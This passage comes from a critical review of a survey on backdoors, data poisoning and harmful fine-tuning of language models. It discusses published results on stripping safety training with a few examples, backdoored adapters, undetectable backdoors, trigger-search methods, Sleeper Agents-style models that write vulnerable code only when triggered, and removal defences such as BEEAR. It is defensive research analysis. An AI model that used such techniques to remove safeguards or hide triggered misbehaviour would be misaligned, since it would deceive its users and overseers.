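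How impractical it is to poison 5% of the labels depends on the size of the workforce. One of twenty equally productive annotators could do it by corrupting every label they supply, but one of a thousand supplies only 0.1% of the labels. Poisoning 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to a single topic, murder. It was also enough for the general backdoor when the reinforcement learning ran for twice as long, although the effect was weaker.

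Rando and Tramèr infer from the longer run that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But that run showed the model the same prompts twice, and the size of the dataset never changed, so the experiment couldn't separate the rate from the number of different poisoned examples. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the pretraining finding that the number matters more than the rate.

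They assume, in the attacker's favour, that the developer checks no labels and uses the same prompts in both steps. But they had to use the prompts and answers already in the public dataset, and the answers came from other models, so the attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack. The protection they found comes from the reinforcement learning step, so it may not extend to DPO, which trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices.

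### Fine-tuning a finished model

An attacker can do harmful fine-tuning without access to the developer's data, either by uploading training examples to a fine-tuning service as a customer or by downloading an open model. Customers can also cause the damage by accident with ordinary data. Because there is no trigger, a tester can find the damage by making harmful requests. The damage affects only the fine-tuned copy, whereas poisoned instruction data affects everyone who uses the model.

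Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's then-current GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chatbot on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. They tested the models with 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. They also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and tested it with 59 requests.

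| Study | Model | Training data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
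| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | 6.8% | 94.9% |

Qi and colleagues counted only replies with the worst of five ratings as successes, while Zhan and colleagues also counted replies that answered a harmful request but discouraged the user from acting on it. The 94.9% success rate represents 56 of 59 requests. Many of the test requests came from the same collection as the training requests. The tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of 16 more complex requests when asked directly. It remained about as capable as before, scoring 81.3% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 82.0% for the original.

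Fine-tuning on ten examples can undo safety training that used many thousands. On Llama 2, this took five updates of the weights. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training changes a model only superficially. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer, so fine-tuning only has to change whether it answers. This would also explain why harmful fine-tuning needs so much less data than the agent backdoor in pretraining, which had to teach the model a new link between a trigger and a command.

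Verma and colleagues cite these figures correctly but are less careful with two other studies. In *Language Model Unalignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) obtained harmful answers from ChatGPT 88% of the time after training on 100 examples, and from open models 91% of the time. The survey attributes both results to 100 examples, but the study's abstract gives that number only for ChatGPT. Bhardwaj and Poria present the procedure as a test that exposes harmful knowledge and biases that safety training has hidden but not removed. The test is useful for red teams, but its results don't measure how the unmodified model behaves.

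The other study is that of Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Where a layer of the model computes Wx from its input x, the adapted layer computes

Wx + BAx,

and only the narrow matrices A and B change during training. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together hold 128,000, or 0.2% as many. This made it possible to train the 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor for less than $200.

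The adapted model refused 5 of 520 harmful requests on one benchmark and 5 of 783 on another. Verma and colleagues describe these as refusal rates below 1% on two "established" benchmarks, but Lermen and colleagues created the second for their own study. The rate on that benchmark was 1.9% when it included an additional copyright category that their training data didn't cover. A low refusal rate also doesn't show that the model's attempted answers would be useful to a criminal.

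Accidental damage is smaller but probably more common, since most customers don't want to remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training only for helpfulness may weaken its tendency to refuse. In their tests on Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm, so the damage depends on the customer's training settings as well as the data.

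*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) examines which harmless training examples do the damage, using three Llama chatbots and one from Google's Gemma family. In the passage that Verma and colleagues quote, the researchers report that the most damaging examples often contained lists, bullet points or mathematics. They noticed this by reading the examples their method had selected. The pattern is a useful hint about what to test, but it doesn't establish that the format causes the harm, so it would be premature to ban lists from training data.

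Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without a trigger and 63.3% with one. Rando and Tramèr found that supervised training on their poisoned data produced no backdoor for unfamiliar requests, and they attributed the backdoor's generality to reinforcement learning. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result qualifies that claim, because supervised training can evidently produce a general backdoor too when the attacker writes the answers.

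All these figures describe models that newer ones have replaced. The results for open models are more likely to still apply, because anyone who has the weights can keep training them and no provider can intervene. Removing safety training also takes less computing time than it did. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing it from Meta's Llama 3 on a single graphics processor in one minute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter one. The result fits in an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, so thousands of people can download one person's work.

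The 2023 results are a weaker guide to today's fine-tuning services because providers can change what data they accept and can test the fine-tuned models. OpenAI introduced mitigations after Zhan and colleagues reported their attack, but the researchers did not consider the problem solved. In results published in October 2025, Souly and colleagues still managed to implant a backdoor through OpenAI's service, but they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same model as in 2023. Their result is evidence that the problem lasted, but it does not show how well newer models resist such attacks.

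### Tampered weights and adapters

An attacker can also publish a corrupted model, or part of one, and wait for people to download it. The survey covers this in one sentence that mentions two studies. It deserves more coverage because the victim may be a company that chose its own training data carefully and never used a fine-tuning service.

The first study, *The Philosopher's Stone* by Dong and colleagues (2023), concerns adapters. Users share adapters like software plug-ins because they are small and fit onto a model that many people already have. The researchers built adapters with hidden backdoors for models of up to 33 billion parameters. Some made the model misuse software tools, and others made it spread chosen misinformation. The researchers could train a malicious adapter on poisoned data or, without such a dataset, turn an existing popular adapter into a malicious one. The second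 method is more worrying for users because an adapter's popularity helps make it look safe.

In the second study, Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a model's weights so as to expose the data that someone else later used to fine-tune it. The update rule for training helps to explain how weights can reveal data. Suppose one unit of the model computes h = w · x from an input x. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (∂L/∂h)x, so a training step changes w by

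−η(∂L/∂h)x,

which is a scaled copy of the input. Normally, the traces of many examples pile up in the same weights and blur together. An attacker who has prepared the weights in advance may be able to keep some of them apart, and recover them after gaining access to the tuned model.

Another 2024 paper, *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models*, has the more modest aim of improving membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital had fine-tuned a model on its patients' files, a correct guess could reveal that someone was a patient there. The researchers found that poisoning the model before fine-tuning made such guesses much more precise, for both image and language models.

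Neither attack fits the survey's picture of the attacker as an insider or a state. The attacker needs a model's weights, but anyone can download an open model, alter it and upload it again under a plausible name. Developers tend to trust models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face, according to the paper on the membership attack. It recommends that publishers provide checksums, the same kind of digital fingerprint that protects web datasets from altered downloads. A checksum will expose a modified copy of a well-known model, but it won't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

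## How hard backdoors are to detect and remove

If a company downloads a model and has no trustworthy original to compare it with, it has to examine the model itself. In the 2025 version of the survey, Verma and colleagues warn that finding backdoors and recovering their triggers "can be costly or impossible", drawing on a mathematical proof and a public competition.

The difficulty of detecting a backdoor depends on what the defender can examine. A developer who still has the training data can search it for suspicious documents. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test its behaviour, although ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger. Someone with the weights can also search for inputs that set off unwanted behaviour. The survey partly merges these tasks, treating embedding comparisons, behavioural tests and analysis of odd outputs as parts of one process. The proof and the competition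 both concern a defender who has the weights, so neither shows how hard it is to find poisoned documents before training, when the developer can still remove them.

### A proof about dishonest vendors

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, imagine a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for judging loan applications. The consultancy plants a backdoor and then sells applicants advice on which details to change slightly, such as their salary, to guarantee approval. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the bank has no feasible way to tell this model from one without a backdoor, even though it receives the whole model, including its weights.

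The proof depends on obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. An honest firm might do this to protect its methods or its training data. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

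The consultancy first converts its trained network into a circuit C, made of simple logical operations, and adds a hidden check. The check reads the least significant digits of the input, z, as a possible password. The circuit gives the attacker's chosen answer if

G(z) = G(s),

where s is a secret, and otherwise behaves like C. The function G is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. The consultancy then obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a neural network.

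To see why the bank can't find the check, suppose the consultancy had used a truly random string r of 2λ bits in place of G(s). No efficient algorithm could notice the difference. But G has at most 2^λ possible outputs among 2^(2λ) strings of that length, so the chance that any password produces r is at most

2^λ ÷ 2^(2λ) = 2^(−λ).

With λ = 128, that is less than one in 10^38. The check would almost certainly never pass, so the circuit would give the same outputs as C. Obfuscation would then make it indistinguishable from the honest model. No efficient algorithm can detect either step, so none can distinguish the real backdoored model from the honest one. The full construction adds a digital signature, so that an applicant who has bought one altered application can't work out how to alter another.

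Text has no least significant digits, so for language models the password has to be hidden in the wording of the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable way to hide it exists and give a pattern of deliberate typos as an example. They also assume the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation and of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers have candidates for both. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to later work.

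The theorem covers an attacker who trains the model, rewrites it and delivers it, but not the pear grower, who supplies only web pages and can't insert a password check or obfuscate the result. Kalavasis and colleagues treat data poisoning as a different notion of backdoor. The proof therefore justifies the word "impossible" when the vendor is dishonest, but has little bearing on most of the attacks in the survey's data-centric class.

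The bank has some options even against a vendor. The theorem compares an obfuscated backdoored model with an obfuscated honest one, so it doesn't apply if the bank refuses obfuscated models. An undetectable backdoor may also be easy to disable. Adding a little noise to the inputs would destroy a password in the last digits, and a second language model could correct the typos. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest both remedies but expect that modified attacks could get around them.

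### A competition to find triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a more practical test. The organisers used Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback to poison five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with its own trigger. They poisoned 25% of the training data, five times the share the original attack needed, to make sure the backdoors were strong.

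Entrants had to find, for each of five models, a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores, and the organisers added up the five models' average scores. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the no-trigger total to the planted-trigger total. The next two scored −29.7 and −20.4, and five entries stayed above zero.

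Testing every possible string was out of the question. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, which allow roughly 3 × 10^22 strings of five. The two leading entries narrowed the search by comparing the models' embeddings of individual tokens. Tokens from a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. For each token i, the winners computed the distance

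‖v_i(A) − v_i(B)‖

between its embeddings in models A and B. They listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances between the model under study and each of the other four, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are fewer than a billion strings of five tokens.

The winners then started from random strings, changed one token at a time and kept any change that lowered the score. Two of the models often refused requests in nearly the same words, so the winners could also use gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely.

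The third-placed team used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing embeddings. The algorithm kept the five best strings so far, recombined and altered them, and used gradients to improve them. It looked for strings that made the opening words of harmful answers more likely, because that likelihood was faster to compute than the reward. The team took those answers from another poisoned model that was already public. The method worked on four models but had little effect on the fifth.

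One entrant recovered one trigger exactly and all but the final character of another. But the organisers had revealed a month before the deadline that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, and the entrant used this hint to complete words by hand.

A search can also find a string that works but isn't the planted trigger. For one model, the winners' string produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. Such a string doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since search methods can find strings that jailbreak ordinary models too. All five models in the competition were poisoned and the entrants knew it, so it didn't test whether they could tell a backdoored model from an ordinary one. Searching for a trigger that is known to exist is easier than deciding whether a model is safe to use.

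Verma and colleagues conclude from the competition that even the best detection methods have "limited success". This understates how well the leading entries did, and the source they cite for it is a paper on jailbreaks by the winning team. But the favourable conditions justify some of their caution. The survey describes the method as comparing a compromised model with a clean one, whereas the leading entrants compared several poisoned models that shared a base and most of their training. This probably worked better than a comparison with a clean base model would have, because the effects of ordinary training largely cancelled out, making the triggers easier to find. Rando and colleagues call access to several such models unlikely in practice, and they leave open whether the methods would work at lower poisoning rates.

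### Training the backdoor away

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. The obvious approach is more safety training, but evidence that it works is mixed. Xu and colleagues' backdoors survived training on other tasks, Souly and colleagues' faded slowly during pretraining on clean data, and Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor did not survive post-training.

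*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reports the best-known negative result. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the next. Neither further safety fine-tuning nor RLHF removed the backdoor. Adversarial training, which provokes a model into bad behaviour and trains it to behave better, could even reinforce the backdoor. A plausible reason is that the provoking prompts lacked the real trigger, so the model learned to distinguish the trigger from imitations. Verma and colleagues cite this experiment only as evidence of the limits of alignment, so a reader looking up how to remove a backdoor could easily miss it.

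Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, examined when safety training does work. They first fine-tuned two Llama 2 chatbots and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples, without a backdoor, to remove their refusals. They then retrained the models on 20 harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models. On 300 test requests, harmful answers fell from at least 94% to zero. A company that has accidentally damaged a model's refusals may be able to restore them with little training data.

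Next, they fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests containing the trigger that the models answered, before realignment and after the lightest and heaviest of three levels of realignment.

| Model | Trigger | Before | Lightest realignment | Heaviest realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | A few words | 94.7% | 42.0% | 0.7% |
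| Llama 2, 13 billion | A few words | 97.3% | 24.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A few words | 95.0% | 91.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Long sentence | 96.3% | 91.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Long sentence | 99.0% | 93.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Long sentence | 96.0% | 95.7% | 72.0% |

Without the long trigger, the backdoored models refused more than 99% of the same requests, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test.

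To explain why length matters, Cao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between sets of activations in the 7-billion-parameter model, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. With a short trigger, the activations for a request plus the trigger closely resembled those for the request alone (0.82 to 0.95 in the middle layers). With a long trigger, they resembled those for the trigger alone much more. Realignment uses requests without the trigger, so it probably also changes the model's response to a short trigger but leaves its response to a long one mostly intact. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by altering the activations directly.

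Verma and colleagues report that this unalignment resists realignment. They don't mention that the short triggers failed to persist or that heavier realignment weakened the long ones. Cao and colleagues warn that heavy realignment also makes the models less useful. They report that scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot follows instructions, fell 15%, 25% and 9% below those of the original models, but planting the backdoor caused part of that drop. The heaviest realignment lowered the backdoored models' scores by about 6%, 18% and 4%.

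Long triggers would also change the search. Many exceeded the competition's limit of 15 tokens. A defender wouldn't need to recover every word, since on the smaller Llama model a trigger with a random quarter of its words missing still worked 86.7% of the time. But none of its six fragments worked more than 6.7% of the time alone, so a search that builds the trigger piece by piece would show little progress at first.

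### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed removal results. In six backdoored models, adding the trigger moved the internal representations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A defender might therefore be able to imitate the trigger's effect inside the model without knowing any of its words.

Their method alternates between two steps. With the weights w fixed, it looks for a single shift δ that, when added to the representations at one layer, makes the model misbehave on many prompts. It does this by minimizing

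L_bad(w, δ) − L_safe(w, δ),

where L_bad is low when the model gives unwanted answers and L_safe is low when it gives safe ones. The method then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to minimize

L_safe(w, δ) + L_task(w),

so that the model behaves safely despite the shift and still handles ordinary requests, which L_task measures without it. A new search for δ follows, and the process repeats until the model's general performance stabilizes.

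Zeng and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the first seven models' answers to 120 harmful requests, and a program checked code from the eighth for vulnerabilities.

| Backdoored models | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Four Llama 2 chatbots, fine-tuned, short triggers | 76–83% | 4–8% |
| One Llama 2 chatbot, fine-tuned, 60-token trigger | 82% | 0% |
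| Two Llama 2 models, poisoned human feedback | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| One Mistral model, vulnerable code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The 60-token trigger follows the design of Cao and colleagues, so in this case BEEAR removed a kind of backdoor that had partly survived realignment. BEEAR took 0.1 hours, while a rival method that searched for trigger words took 22.7 hours on eight powerful graphics processors. The rival method did slightly better when it was given the trigger's exact length and position, with 3.3% of attacks still succeeding compared with 4.2% for BEEAR. When it was given the wrong position, 71.7% still succeeded.

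The defender needs the model's weights and examples of the behaviour to prevent. For the jailbreak backdoors, these examples were easy to supply. The researchers used 400 harmful requests, with the model's own refusals as safe answers and the word "Sure" as the start of an unwanted answer. They also used 300 ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness. For the code backdoor, though, they used 1,000 examples of vulnerable code held out from the attacker's dataset, and few real defenders would have examples so close to the attacker's own.

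The result on code is weaker evidence in other ways too. The test used a small replica of the *Sleeper Agents* attack, and 17 tasks are too few to show that the backdoor was gone. A repaired model that still wrote vulnerable code in 16% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of writing none in 17 tries.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the attacker's goal is not among the behaviours the defender has listed. The pear grower's backdoor is an example, because a safety team would be unlikely to train a model against recommending pear cake. The researchers also didn't test backdoors designed to resist the method. The repaired models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than the backdoored ones, but some of the attacks had considerably lowered the backdoored models' scores, and the researchers used no other test of general ability. Verma and colleagues explain the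 method accurately but leave out its results and these limits.

### The survey's other defences

In a table of defences, Verma and colleagues list model merging and denoised product-of-experts as protections against backdoors, again without results. Merging typically averages the weights of two or more models. If two models started from the same weights w₀ and training changed them by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the merged model has weights

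w₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2.

If only one of two models has a backdoor, merging them halves the change that produced it, which may be enough to stop the backdoor from working. But merging also dilutes the useful things each model has learned. The defender needs a second model with a compatible structure and some reason to believe that it doesn't have the same backdoor.

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each answer. The defender trains the main model alongside a smaller one that is meant to learn simple shortcuts, such as the link between a trigger and a label. Once the small model predicts a poisoned example well, that example has less effect on the main model's training. The defender can discard the small model afterwards. The "denoised" version also deals with false labels. This defence requires access to the training process, so it can help a developer who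 suspects poisoned data but not a customer who has downloaded a finished model.

The survey lists more defences against harmful fine-tuning, which apply at different stages. Before release, a developer can use Vaccine, which trains the model to stay safe when its internal representations are disturbed, or Representation Noising, which tries to erase harmful information so that later training can't easily bring it back. During fine-tuning, a provider can use Safe LoRA, which limits an adapter's changes to directions associated with safe behaviour. It needs an aligned and an unaligned version of the model but no extra training data. After fine-tuning, Antidote removes weights it identifies as harmful.

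Verma and colleagues recommend these methods without comparing their measured results, and they don't say clearly enough that the choice depends on who does the fine-tuning. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can apply any of them. If an attacker downloads an open model, only the protections already in its weights can help. Even a service can't rely on filtering customers' data alone. The survey cites Virus, a 2025 attack whose harmful training data gets past moderation filters and still weakens the model's refusals.

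Verma and colleagues also advise developers to secure the whole supply chain, drawing on a secure software development framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They recommend verifying the integrity of model files throughout development and isolating external tools. This advice is sound, and the proof about dishonest vendors strengthens the case for it, because if examining a finished model can't show whether it has a backdoor, buyers need to know who trained it and how.

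For poisoned data, records of where each document came from are at least as important as integrity checks. A digital fingerprint can't expose a web page that was already poisoned when the developer collected it. With source records, a developer who discovers one poisoned page could find others from the same source, remove them and work out which models need retraining.
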